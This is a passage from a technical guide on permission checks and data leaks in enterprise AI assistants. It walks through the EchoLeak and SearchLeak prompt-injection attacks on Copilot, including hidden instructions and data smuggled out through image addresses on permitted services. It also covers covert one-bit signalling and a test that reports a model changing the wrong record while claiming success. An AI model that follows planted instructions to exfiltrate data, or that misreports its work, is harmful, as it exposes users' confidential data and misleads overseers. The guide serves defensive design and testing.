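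In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) randomly changed the sensitivity labels on up to 5% of the items in an index. In another test, an attacker planted documents with forged tenant labels, at rates of up to 10%. With the permission check switched on, no forbidden item reached the model in either test. Liu and colleagues cite this study in their survey of earlier work, but they write, contrary to its results, that one type of search remains vulnerable when 5% to 10% of its labels are corrupted.

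Thornton explains that the check also compares tenants. The random errors did not change the tenant labels, and the forged labels affected only the attacker's own documents. This is reassuring for an accounting service with many client companies, but much less so for a single company, where the clerk and the payroll file belong to the same tenant and a correct sensitivity label may be all that stops the clerk from reading the file. Thornton also warns that targeted forgery could work if people who upload documents can choose the labels, so the system should assign them.

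### Filters that depend on the wording

A company whose documents are poorly labelled might use a model to recognise confidential material from its wording. Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, tested a filter of this kind for car engineers. It checks the user's question, not the documents, and decides whether the question may go to an outside company's model. If the filter misses a sensitive question, the outside company receives the confidential information in it.

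The filter caught 99.01% of sensitive questions that named a project. On a test set that also included sensitive questions without project names, it caught 74.35%. Liu and colleagues give the second figure as the result for questions without names, but it covers both kinds. The set had 101 questions with names and 90 without, so the share for the harder kind works out as

$$\frac{0.7435 \times 191 - 0.9901 \times 101}{90} \approx \frac{142 - 100}{90} \approx 47\%$$

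One of the harder questions is why a door bracket has to move and what is wrong with its present position. The question contains no code name but reveals a weakness in the design. A human expert caught 76.44% on the mixed set, little better than the filter, so a larger model may not solve the problem. Such a filter can't replace an access list, though it can reduce accidents.

### The Copilot label fault of early 2026

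A correct label protects a document only if the software enforces it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's email and documents, and companies can set a data loss prevention policy to stop it from using anything labelled "Confidential". *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, an article by an administrator, describes a test in which the policy worked properly. Copilot found a labelled test email about an invented project but replied that it could not disclose the contents.

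Customers reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot was summarising emails despite their labels. The fault occurred in the "work tab" of Copilot Chat and affected emails in the Drafts and Sent Items folders, according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and began to deploy a fix in early February. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that threads in the sent folder presumably include incoming messages.

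Microsoft confirmed the fault on 18 February and said the fix had gone out worldwide, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). In its defence, the company said nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see.

That defence concerns the access lists, and it is plausible, because people can normally read their own drafts and sent mail. But the label was meant to keep the text from the assistant even when the user could read it. Once Copilot has summarised a confidential draft, the user can paste the summary into an unlabelled document. The administrator whose article describes the rule was among the affected customers and hadn't noticed the fault. A company that relies on labels should therefore put a labelled test message in every folder the assistant can search, and regularly ask the assistant about it.

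### Several copies under different rules

The same contract may be in the document store, in three mailboxes as an attachment and in the sales system. The document store checks group membership, the mail system checks who owns the mailbox, and the sales system may check which region a salesperson covers. If an administrator removes a clerk from the document store's access list, the clerk can still read the attachment in their mailbox, and an assistant that indexes both systems will still find it.

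The simplest approach is to choose one system as the authority for each type of document and index only the copy there. If other systems must also be indexed, the software can compare hashes to find identical files and apply the strictest of their access lists. Hash comparison misses altered copies, such as a contract exported as plain text, so the company may have to leave some mailboxes and export folders out of the index.

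### How long a revoked right stays usable

Suppose that at 9:00 an administrator revokes the clerk's right to read a file about a dispute with Lindner Print. The index copies the access lists every four hours and last did so at 8:00. The assistant caches finished answers for a day so that it can repeat them without another search. The clerk asks one question about the dispute at 8:30 and a new one at 11:30. The table shows when the text stops being available by each route.

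| Route to the text | No live check | Live check on searches | Live check on searches and stored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| New search | 12:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| Answer cached at 8:30 | 8:30 next day | 8:30 next day | 9:00 |
| Answer cached at 11:30 | 11:30 next day | Assistant never creates it | Assistant never creates it |
| Chat history and agent's memory | When someone deletes them | When someone deletes them | 9:00 |

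The delays add up because an outdated index can produce a new cached answer. In the worst case, the administrator revokes the right just after one synchronisation and the clerk asks just before the next:

$$4 \text{ hours} + 24 \text{ hours} = 28 \text{ hours}$$

The time each synchronisation takes adds to the delay. If the cache restarts the 24-hour period whenever someone uses an answer, a question asked every morning can keep its answer cached indefinitely.

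The live check in the search adapter stops search from returning a document as soon as a user loses access to it. If the adapter caches the document store's decisions for five minutes to reduce traffic, the document can still appear in results for up to five minutes. The check can only remove results, so newly granted access still depends on the index. A colleague who gains access at 9:00 can't find the document through search until the index is updated at 12:00. People will complain about that delay, but hardly anyone complains about keeping access too long, so the company has to look for outdated access itself.

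Synchronisation can also miss a change altogether. A program that copies only recently modified files may skip one whose permissions changed but whose text didn't. A permission change on one folder can affect thousands of files below it. Comparing all the permission lists occasionally, perhaps at weekends, catches changes the regular runs missed.

Deleting a document doesn't always remove it from the index. Some vector databases only mark an embedding as deleted and keep it until someone rebuilds the index. Liu and colleagues cite *Ghost Vectors*, a study that partly reconstructed text from these embeddings. An ordinary search won't return them, so the risk comes from people who can read the database's files. After deleting payroll documents, a company should rebuild the index instead of waiting for the next routine clean-up.

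### Permissions on what the assistant writes

The assistant's own output needs permissions too. A summary of the directors' memo about buying Lindner Print can reveal as much as the memo, but the software may save it as a new document that belongs to whoever asked for it. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in document retrieval, warns that when stored answers contain sensitive data, later queries can retrieve it or unauthorised users can access it.

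A safe rule is that someone may read a derived text only if they may read all its sources:

$$R(t) = \bigcap_{d \in S(t)} R(d)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the set of sources of text $t$, and $R(d)$ is the set of people who may read source $d$. If a summary draws on an invoice open to 40 people and a memo open to 5 of them, only those 5 may read the summary. The sources should include every passage in the model's context, even passages the answer doesn't cite, because the model may have used them.

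The software should store the source identifiers with the text and apply the rule each time someone opens the text. A stored list of permitted readers would go out of date like any other copy. In a long conversation, each answer also inherits the sources of the earlier ones, so the set of permitted readers keeps shrinking. Starting a new conversation for each new subject prevents this.

The rule applies differently to each kind of stored text:

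- **Conversation history.** The software adds earlier messages to the context, so the model can repeat the Lindner file at 11:30 without searching for it. The software has to recheck the sources of old messages before each new turn and leave out those the user may no longer read.
- **Agent memory.** Notes that an agent keeps between tasks need their sources as well. A note such as "Lindner Print may be for sale" is short and useful, and nobody can tell later that it came from the directors' memo unless the software recorded it.
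- **Caches.** A cache that looks up answers by question alone would give the clerk an answer written for a director. It may share an answer only after checking that the new reader has access to all the sources.
- **Logs.** A log of complete prompts contains every passage the model received, including payroll, and developers often read logs to find faults. It is safer to log document identifiers and keep the full text, if investigators need it, in a separate store with few readers and a short deletion period.

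Knowledge graphs are easy to overlook when checking permissions. A program builds one by extracting names of people, companies and systems from documents and linking each name to the passages that mention it. A search can then start from a permitted passage about a supplier and follow the supplier's name to other passages. In Thornton's main test, the names had no permission labels because they came from several tenants' documents. The ordinary search leaked nothing, but following the links brought in forbidden items for 334 of 350 normal questions. On average, 16 of the 110 items in the context were forbidden.

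The leaks occurred without an attacker, and with real data as well as synthetic data. With real emails from the energy company Enron, which Thornton divided into departments, 139 of 200 questions caused leaks. With companies' annual reports, which share fewer names, 17 of 200 did. Checking each item after following the links eliminated the leaks in all three datasets and added less than a millisecond. The check also discarded the names, because they had no owner. Removing the forbidden items and the names cut the context by about half. Thornton suggests recording which tenants' documents mention each name, so that the search can keep more of them, but didn't test this.

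### What the rule costs in a shared chat

In a chat with several people, everyone sees the answer, so the assistant may use only documents that all of them may read. Suppose eight people share a chat, and each may read 80% of the relevant documents, independently of the others. The share that all eight may read is

$$0.8^8 \approx 17\%$$

Colleagues' access rights usually overlap more than this, so the real loss should be smaller. But one member with few rights is enough to make the assistant nearly useless. If the head of finance invites an outside auditor to the chat, the assistant can no longer answer from most internal files, and it has to hide earlier answers that the auditor isn't allowed to read.

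The assistant could instead send a fuller answer privately to the person who asked. The software must then keep that answer out of the context for later public replies. People will also copy private answers into the chat, which no permission rule in the assistant can prevent.

The rule is too strict for some texts that a company wants to share. Total sales for the year come from thousands of invoices that few employees are allowed to read, but the total may belong in the staff newsletter. Someone with access to the sources should be able to approve a particular version of the text for a wider group. As with a payment, the approval should cover only what that person saw on the screen.

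### Cleaning up before and after indexing

A company can't review every file before it starts, so it should begin with those that combine many readers and sensitive content.

1. List each document with the number of people who can open it. Count the members of all groups, including indirect ones, and treat a link that works for the whole company as access for all staff.
2. Search the most widely shared documents for salaries, bank details, health information, contracts and passwords. A model can suggest candidates for a person to review.
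3. Ask the owner of each risky file to restrict it. If there is no owner or no reply, leave the file out of the index.
4. Index the remaining documents and refuse any passage without an access list. Send the refusals to someone who can repair them, or staff will conclude that the assistant doesn't know anything.
5. Sign in as a test user with a new employee's rights and ask about pay, redundancies and planned acquisitions. Any confidential answer leads back to a list that still needs fixing.
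6. Measure the delay from revocation to refusal. Create a document with an invented phrase, let the test user ask about it, and then revoke access. Repeat the question every few minutes in a new search, in the old conversation and through the cache, until each one refuses.

The company should repeat the last step at random times, because a single test may happen to fall just before a synchronisation. With a four-hour interval, the average delay for new searches is two hours, but the longest of ten random tests should come to about

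$$4 \times \frac{10}{11} \approx 3.6 \text{ hours}$$

The company should also test different ways a user can lose access, such as being removed from a group or having the file moved to a restricted folder, since the software may handle one correctly and miss the other. For payroll files, even a short delay in revoking access may be unacceptable. The company can then require a live permission check on every route or keep those files out of the assistant.

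## Stopping leaks of documents the user may read

A live permission check keeps the payroll file from a clerk who has lost access to it. It doesn't stop the agent from leaking files the clerk may still read, because the agent reads them with the clerk's rights. Suppose a customer's letter contains hidden instructions to collect other customers' discounts and send them to an outside address. The clerk may read both the letter and the discounts, so even a filter as strict as Arceo and Narsing's, which let no forbidden passage through, would return both.

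The discounts leak if the model follows the instructions in the letter and there is a way to send data out of the company. Microsoft (2025) explains that these attacks depend on the application having the same access as its user. The data can leave through an email function, but an image in the assistant's answer may be enough.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that one email from outside could make Copilot send out the most sensitive information in its context. The recipient didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked if they later asked Copilot an ordinary question and its search retrieved the email. To make that likely, the researchers wrote a long email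 that covered many common office subjects.

The attack got past four controls:

| Control | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Keep malicious instructions from the model | The email addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove outside links and images from answers | It didn't recognise an alternative way of writing them |
| List of permitted image sources | Stop the browser from loading images from unknown sites | A permitted Microsoft Teams service fetched outside addresses on request |
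| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot used | The email asked its reader not to refer to it |

When an answer contains an image, the browser automatically requests it from the image's address. Copilot had written the stolen information into that address, so the request sent the information to the attacker's server even if the server returned no image.

The table omits access control because the attack broke no access rules. Copilot was acting for the recipient, who had the email in their own mailbox and was allowed to open the files. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Tighter access lists would only have reduced what Copilot could find.

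Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the researchers published it, and said that no customers had been affected. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, the company reportedly also added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Without those messages, Copilot may miss relevant information.

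Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text gets a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Aim sold a product to detect such violations. Willison sees no need for the term, because models have never been able to reliably take into account where a text came from, and he had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products.

### SearchLeak, a year later

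*SearchLeak* (2026) describes another attack on Copilot, which the data-security company Varonis disclosed on 15 June 2026. The victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contains text for Copilot's search box, which Copilot follows as an instruction. In the published example, Copilot finds an email and puts its title, which may include a login code, into the address of an image.

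Copilot now had a safeguard that turned images in its answers into harmless text, but it ran only after an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot generated it, so the browser had already requested the image before the safeguard ran. The request went to Bing, a permitted source, and the servers behind Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's URL.

In SearchLeak, the instructions arrived in a link, so the attacker needed the victim to click but did not need a poisoned document. Excluding all outside email from the search would have stopped EchoLeak but not SearchLeak. As in EchoLeak, Copilot worked with the victim's full access rights, and a permitted Microsoft service passed on the stolen data. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that it looks for variants of reported flaws, but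 this variant still worked in 2026.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical. On the usual ten-point severity scale, Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft has fixed it, and there are no reports of real attacks, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*. Varonis also lists salary files and acquisition plans among the possible targets, which is plausible because Copilot could read them, but the published example took only an email title.

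### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

EchoLeak, like the Supabase demonstration, combined the three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises removing one of them because detection isn't reliable enough. He considers even the 95% detection rate that sellers may advertise inadequate for security, because an attacker can keep trying.

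Good evidence supports his view. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes how a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences. The original papers on most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human participants in a competition defeated all 12.

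A more capable model may not help either. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied a different threat, in which a user tries to copy a whole document store by asking questions. Across 14 models, those better at following instructions tended to leak more. The results also depended heavily on the attack. On a collection of company emails, one method extracted 88.3% of the passages it could have obtained from a system using Gemini 3 Flash, but only 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. Another method extracted 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3, so testing only the first would have made that model look safe.

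Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. For each session $s$, let $a_s$, $b_s$ and $c_s$ be 1 if the agent has the property and 0 if it doesn't:

- $a_s$: it processes untrustworthy input.
- $b_s$: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- $c_s$: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent may work without supervision only if

$$a_s + b_s + c_s \leq 2$$

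The rule's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes as well as communication. Here is how the two apply to the accounts assistant when it has read a customer's letter and the company's records in the same session:

| Next step | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Show the clerk a summary, with no route out | Incomplete | Allowed |
| Book a refund to the account on file | Incomplete | Needs supervision |
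| Email someone outside the company | Complete | Needs supervision |

A hijacked agent could pay out money through the refund without sending any private data to an attacker. Willison welcomed the broader rule for covering such cases. He later objected, posting as simonw, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to make changes as safe. An agent without private data can still do harm, for example by following instructions on a web page to cancel orders. Meta states that following the rule is not sufficient and that the rule doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges.

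If an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check. Human approval is only as reliable as the reviewer, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among the requests they reviewed.

The main objection to both rules is that they exclude the most useful agents. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, gives customer records and invoices as examples of private data, customers' emails and supplier documents as examples of untrusted input, and email as a way to send data out. An accounts assistant needs all of these. Meta concedes that some popular uses are hard to fit within its rule, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or pointless.

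But an agent can limit a property instead of giving it up entirely. Meta treats an email agent that can write only to trusted recipients as satisfying the rule. Most of an accounts assistant's messages go to people the company already knows, so it can do most of its job under that restriction. The objection is much stronger for a general assistant that has to handle whatever arrives in a manager's inbox.

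### Choosing which routes to close

Microsoft advises companies to assume in their designs that some injections will succeed. Four limits would keep a successful injection from making the accounts assistant leak data. The table shows how they would work against the two Copilot attacks and a letter that gets the agent to email data to an outside address.

| Limit | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Email to an outside address |
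|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients on file only | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped, unless the attacker is on file |
| No outside links or images | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Separate sessions for outside mail and records | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Labels that block sending | Stopped if loading an image counts as sending | Stopped if loading an image counts as sending | Stopped |

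These entries follow from how the attacks work, but nobody has tested this combination. Reddy and Gujral's longer table of remedies for EchoLeak is also theoretical, since they ran no experiments.

In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) argues that the route for sending data out is generally the easiest of the three properties to remove. For the accounts assistant, blocking outside links and images is the least disruptive way to start, because the clerk loses very little.

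### No outside links or images

The assistant's answers should appear as text, without external images or clickable external links. When the clerk needs a link to an invoice, the software can create it from the invoice number, so the model never writes an address. The security company Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses.

Links need the same treatment as images. An early version of EchoLeak used a link that would have leaked the data when the user clicked it. The software also has to remove links and images before it displays any part of the answer, a lesson Varonis draws from SearchLeak. Varonis also recommends checking each permitted site for services that fetch other addresses, which is unnecessary if the software blocks all outside images.

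The agent's own web requests can leak data in the same way. Meta suggests that an agent visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it constructed, because a constructed address can contain private data. This rules out open web research in a session with company records. Clerks would also have to copy a supplier's link by hand, a small inconvenience.

### Recipients on file

The email adapter already takes the recipient's address from the customer's file, and it must do the same for copies and automatic forwarding. The agent must not be able to add addresses to the file, or an attacker would get it to add one before sending the email. If a customer's new tax adviser needs an invoice, the clerk has to send it by hand or wait until someone has added the adviser to the file.

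This limit fails when the attacker is a customer. Lindner Paint's address is on file, so if it sends the letter with the hidden instructions, the agent could send it Lindner Print's discounts. In a task about one customer, the adapters should therefore return only that customer's records. The agent then can't compare two customers in a task that includes email, but clerks rarely need to email such a comparison.

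Colleagues' contact details are also on file. Microsoft warns that a hijacked agent could send colleagues links to fake login pages, and that these messages would pass the usual checks because they come from a real employee's account. The adapter can remove links from messages the agent writes.

Even without a readable message, an attacker may learn something from whether the agent acts at all. Microsoft gives the example of leaking one bit, a single yes or no, by calling a tool or leaving it alone. Suppose the agent can reserve times on a public booking page. A hidden instruction could make it reserve a time only if the first digit of a login code is 5 or higher. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker would need about

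$$\log_2 10^6 \approx 20$$

such signals to learn all of it. A limit of one reservation per task makes this very slow, and most login codes would expire first. A secret that stays the same for years would remain at risk.

### Separate sessions for letters and records

The company can also keep the customer's letter and other customers' records out of the same context. One session reads the letter, with no access to records and no way to send anything. It fills in a short form:

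```json
{
  "invoice_id": "2071",
  "claimed_amount": 8000,
  "reason": "paid_twice"
}
```

The amount is in cents, and the reason has to come from a fixed list. A second session works with the records and receives only this form, because a free-text summary from the first session could carry the hidden instructions into the second. An attacker can still influence the values, for example by claiming the wrong amount, but the refund checks catch that.

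This arrangement works well for standard cases, but not for a three-page complaint about deliveries, discounts and a broken promise, because the form has no room for the argument. Either the clerk has to read that letter, or the assistant can process it with the customer's records in a session that cannot send anything.

Meta also allows an agent's access to change within a session, but only in one direction. An agent can start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal systems. The clerk can read the result on the screen, but the agent can't email it. Reopening the connection would be dangerous because the agent's context contains outside text and private data.

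Reddy and Gujral recommend a similar separation for search, in which the assistant answers from internal sources by default and includes outside ones only when the user asks. But internal sources can contain text written by outsiders, such as a supplier's bill that the clerk saved in an internal folder or a complaint copied into a customer's record. The software should therefore sort documents by author rather than location, as Meta does in its example of an internal coding agent.

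SearchLeak would get past all this because its instructions arrived as if the user had typed them. Software that accepts requests from links should put the text in the search box and wait for the user to submit it.

### Labels that follow the data

Labels have to follow the data into any text that the model writes from it. The email adapter can therefore apply the rule for saved summaries, that readers need access to every source, before it sends a message $m$:

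$$Q(m) \subseteq \bigcap_{d \in S(m)} R(d)$$

Here $Q(m)$ is the set of recipients, $S(m)$ contains every source in the session's context, and $R(d)$ is the set of people who may receive source $d$, including people outside the company.

Lindner Print may receive its own invoices but not the list of all customers' discounts. If the clerk's session contains both an invoice and that list, the adapter refuses to email Lindner Print. The adapter checks which documents are in the session, not how the email is worded, so the model cannot evade the rule by translating or encoding the discounts. Reddy and Gujral also recommend scanning the text for passwords and personal data, but scanners can miss a secret in an unfamiliar form.

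The rule also blocks harmless messages, such as an email that confirms a delivery date, if the list of discounts is in the context, even when the message doesn't mention it. As with saved texts, the clerk can start a new session with only the invoice or ask someone with authority over the discounts to approve the finished text. If this happens several times a day, staff will copy text into their own email program, which the rule doesn't cover.

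Many companies already use one part of this system, sensitivity labels, to keep certain documents from Copilot. But the clerk can't ask Copilot about a blocked document even when no email is involved, and the Copilot fault of early 2026 showed that the rule can fail unnoticed. Microsoft's research system FIDES applies older information-flow control methods to agents, and CaMeL's tags serve a similar purpose.

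### Secrets pieced together from permitted documents

Private information can leak without an attacker. The clerk is not allowed to read the directors' memo about buying Lindner Print, but does process the company's bills. These include one from a law firm for advice on an acquisition and one from a valuer who visited a printing works. The travel records also show three trips by the finance director to the town where Lindner Print is based. When the clerk asks the assistant why professional fees have doubled, it answers that the company is probably preparing to buy Lindner Print.

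Every document passed the permission check. A clerk could have inferred the purchase without the assistant, but only by suspecting something and looking in three places. The assistant searches all three places to answer a routine question. Its inference may also be wrong, and a false rumour about a purchase can do harm too.

Labels that follow data don't catch this, because the clerk is allowed to read all three sources and therefore also the answer. Nor can the company review every combination in advance. If the clerk may read just 200 documents, the number of possible groups of three is

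$$\binom{200}{3} = 1{,}313{,}400$$

Starting from the secrets is more practical. The company has few planned acquisitions, redundancies or legal disputes at any time, and the people in charge of each one know which bills and bookings could reveal it. They can restrict those documents or keep them out of the assistant's index until the news is public. The clerks who pay the lawyers still need to see the bills, so a small group can still work out the secret.

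The company can also narrow the search, so that the assistant answers a question about fees from the bills without searching the travel records. Reddy and Gujral recommend against mixing content from different users without authorisation. Narrowing the search prevents some accidental discoveries but also loses some good answers, because much of the assistant's value comes from connecting documents that no one has read together. It isn't worth that loss for most subjects, but it probably is for personnel matters, where a few harmless-looking absences and appointments can reveal an illness.

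### Sending a document to the wrong colleague

The clerk can also leak information by making an ordinary request. Suppose Jonas in the warehouse asks what happened with Lindner Print's complaint, and the clerk tells the assistant to send him a summary of the dispute file. The clerk is allowed to read the file and to write to Jonas, whose address is on record. But the file includes a colleague's written warning, which Jonas isn't allowed to read.

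For whole documents, the assistant should send a link instead of a copy. The document store then checks Jonas's rights each time he opens the link, including after he changes jobs.

A summary has no access list of its own, so the adapter has to check whether Jonas may read each source. If he may not read one of them, the assistant can write a new summary from the sources he may read, in a new session that doesn't contain the others. For a mailing list, the software has to check every member, as in a shared chat.

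A strict block would often be wrong, because employees regularly tell colleagues what is in files those colleagues can't open, in many cases as part of their job. The clerk may have good reason to tell Jonas that the customer accepted a replacement delivery. For most files, a warning that names the recipient and the restricted document is enough. The clerk can then shorten the message or send it anyway. Payroll and personnel files justify a block that only their owner can lift.

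Microsoft's assistant in Outlook drafts messages but leaves the user to approve and send them. That gives the clerk a chance to notice the written warning in the summary. The clerk is less likely to catch a leak when the sensitive detail looks harmless or when they don't know what Jonas may read, so the software should display the result of its permission check next to the draft.

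## Testing the checks and watching them in use

A permission result shown next to a draft helps the clerk only if it is correct. A builder or auditor can test this by giving the system requests whose right answers they already know. Most of these tests don't need a language model, because the checks are ordinary software and should work whatever the model produces.

### A table of expected answers

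The test plan starts with a table of users, operations and records. People from the accounts department should fill in the expected answers before anyone runs a test. If a tester copies the answers from the code, the test can't reveal a rule that the programmer misunderstood. Part of the table for the accounts assistant, whose ceiling is 300 euros of refunds per invoice, could look like this:

| User | Operation | Record | Expected answer |
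|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Refund 300 euros | Invoice 2098 | Allow |
| Clerk | Refund 300.01 euros | Invoice 2098 | Refuse |
| Clerk | Refund 80 euros | Overpaid invoice issued to a director | Refuse |
| Head of finance | Refund 80 euros | The same invoice | Allow |
| Clerk | Refund 80 euros | Invoice 7315, another company's | "Not found" |
| Clerk | Refund 80 euros | "Lindner", which fits two customers | Ask which one |
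| Clerk | Search | Payroll file | No result |
| Payroll officer | Search | Payroll file | Return the passage |
| Former clerk | Read | Invoice 2071 | Refuse |

Each test needs a fresh copy of the data, or a refund made in one test will change the result of the next. The test amounts should be right at the limit of 300 euros, because a programmer who writes "less than" instead of "at most" creates an error that appears only at exactly that amount. Some tests must also expect permission, since a system that refuses everything would pass all the others.

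Six users, eight operations and 20 records make 960 combinations, which a script can send to the adapters in minutes. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) generated 60,000 labelled cases to test a rule engine for agents. The engine decided 98.9% of them correctly and never allowed an action it shouldn't have. But the cases were synthetic, so the results don't show whether a company's own rules are right.

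The test data should be as untidy as real data. Sohail and Haider filled their test system with three workspaces, three user roles and three clients called John. They also inspected the database after each run, which proved necessary because a model changed the wrong client and reported success.

### Decoys, bad calls and hidden instructions

Decoy documents can test whether search enforces permissions. The tester puts one in every restricted store, each containing a different invented phrase, then signs in as a clerk without access to those stores and asks about each phrase. The tester has to look for the phrases in the retrieved passages, caches and logs as well as the assistant's answer, because the model may receive a phrase without repeating it. The tester also repeats the payroll search as a payroll officer, who should be able to find the payroll decoy. If the officer can't find it,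 the indexing program may have skipped the file, so the clerk's empty result doesn't show that the permissions work.

Malformed calls should go straight to the adapter. If the tester asks the model for a refund of minus 300 euros, a good model will decline, and the schema check will never run. Besides missing, negative and undeclared values, the script should send:

- the same field twice with different amounts
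- an expired token, a token issued for the calendar server and a token that names no user
- two refunds on one invoice at the same moment
- the same refund again after a broken connection

After each call, the tester checks the finance system for changes. The repeated refund should appear exactly once.

The same script can simulate a completely hijacked model by proposing every call an attacker could want. If it can't send money to an unknown account while using the clerk's session, no text on an invoice can cause such a payment through these adapters either. This is a stricter test than trying an injection, which may fail only because the model didn't follow it.

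Testers still need injections to test behaviour that no fixed rule covers, such as what the agent writes in an answer. They should hide instructions in every source the agent reads, including file names, customer notes, error messages from other systems, stored memories and summaries from sub-agents. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used harmless goals, such as getting an agent to record someone's blood pressure while it was booking a tutor. A harmless goal shows whether the model follows a stranger's instructions at all, because the request contains no obvious harm for the model to recognise. Testers should record separately whether the model proposed the call and whether the call ran. If the model never proposed it, the run didn't test the checks.

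Revocation needs its own tests. An administrator removes the clerk's refund right halfway through a task, and the next refund must fail. The tester repeats this by disabling the clerk's account instead, and also tests revocation while a sub-agent is working and while an approval request is on the screen.

### Counting wrongful refusals

A tester can collect 200 ordinary requests from the past month and run them once with the checks on and once with them off. The run without checks shows which tasks the model fails by itself, so the tester doesn't count those failures as wrongful refusals.

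Some wrongful refusals are unavoidable. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor often has to guess at a value's origin or the user's intention. If it can only allow or refuse, it will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ten defences against prompt injection reduced the completion of ordinary tasks. PIGuard and ProtectAI, two filters that remove suspicious text, cut completion by a quarter to a half on every model. Progent, which restricts tool calls, reduced it by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL stopped the most attacks but also reduced completion the most on four of the five models.

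### Looking for a way around

A check protects only the calls that reach it, so the plan also needs a list of every route to the business systems. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway built into an operating system. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through the gateway. Son later recounted, found 59 paths, six of which reached protected resources without a check, and corrected the claim.

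*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) pairs each kind of route with a test that tries to bypass the check. The routes include files, commands, network requests, stored memory and work passed to other agents. The design's claimed protection doesn't cover any route that a company leaves outside the check. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) likewise excludes from its guarantee the routes where its tests found 11 bypasses.

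For the accounts assistant, the tester should try to connect to the finance database from the agent's machine, open the finance system in the agent's browser and get the invoices through another department's reporting connector. All three attempts should fail. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) notes that when developers add checks tool by tool, one forgotten tool is enough to defeat them. It recommends that the operating system block every network connection except the one to the check, though this does not cover files or shared memory.

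The tester should also find out where the check runs. Son shows that an agent's program can skip a safety library loaded into it, replace the library's functions, or change a refusal into a permission afterwards, even if the library has no bugs.

### A trial with the checks on and off

Sohail and Haider tested the Bounded Autonomy Layer, their software between a model and a client-management system, by running 25 tasks with its checks on and again with them off. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, because a safe result with a weak model would be evidence that the checks worked.

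With the checks off, the model saw every action, not just those the user was allowed to perform. The layer no longer validated arguments, and multi-step jobs ran without the user's confirmation. The client-management system kept its own checks throughout.

A task counted as completed if it had the right outcome, which for a forbidden request was a refusal. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

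| Kind of request | Tasks | Completed, checks on | Completed, checks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the user may not perform | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New records with missing details | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Names that fit several clients | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Jobs with several steps | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Records in another workspace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary work | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Actions not yet published to the agent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
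| Total | 25 | 23 | 17 |

The model took two unsafe actions with the checks off and none with them on. In one, it added a note to the wrong client's record. In the other, it misidentified a client and put incorrect data into that client's record. The application's own checks could not catch either error, because the user was allowed to change both records and the data was valid.

The next table shows where calls stopped. The six calls that waited for the user's confirmation were not necessarily dangerous.

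| Where the call stopped | Checks on | Checks off |
|---|---|---|
| New layer: list of permitted actions | 3 | 0 |
| New layer: validation of arguments | 2 | 0 |
| New layer: user's confirmation | 6 | 0 |
| Application: workspace limits | 2 | 3 |
| Application: authorization | 0 | 3 |
| Application: business rules | 0 | 2 |
| Nowhere, so an unsafe action occurred | 0 | 2 |

The checks also shortened conversations. When a user asked to create a client called Acme, the layer returned an error that named the missing email address and phone number. The model prompted the user for them and created the client after one more exchange. Without the layer, the application returned only "Failed to create client", and the model guessed values until the third attempt succeeded. If the values in that attempt were also guesses, the trial counted a record with invented contact details as a success.

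An ordinary action took about 6.0 seconds with the checks and 4.5 without, so the checks added about 1.5 seconds.

### What the trial leaves unproven

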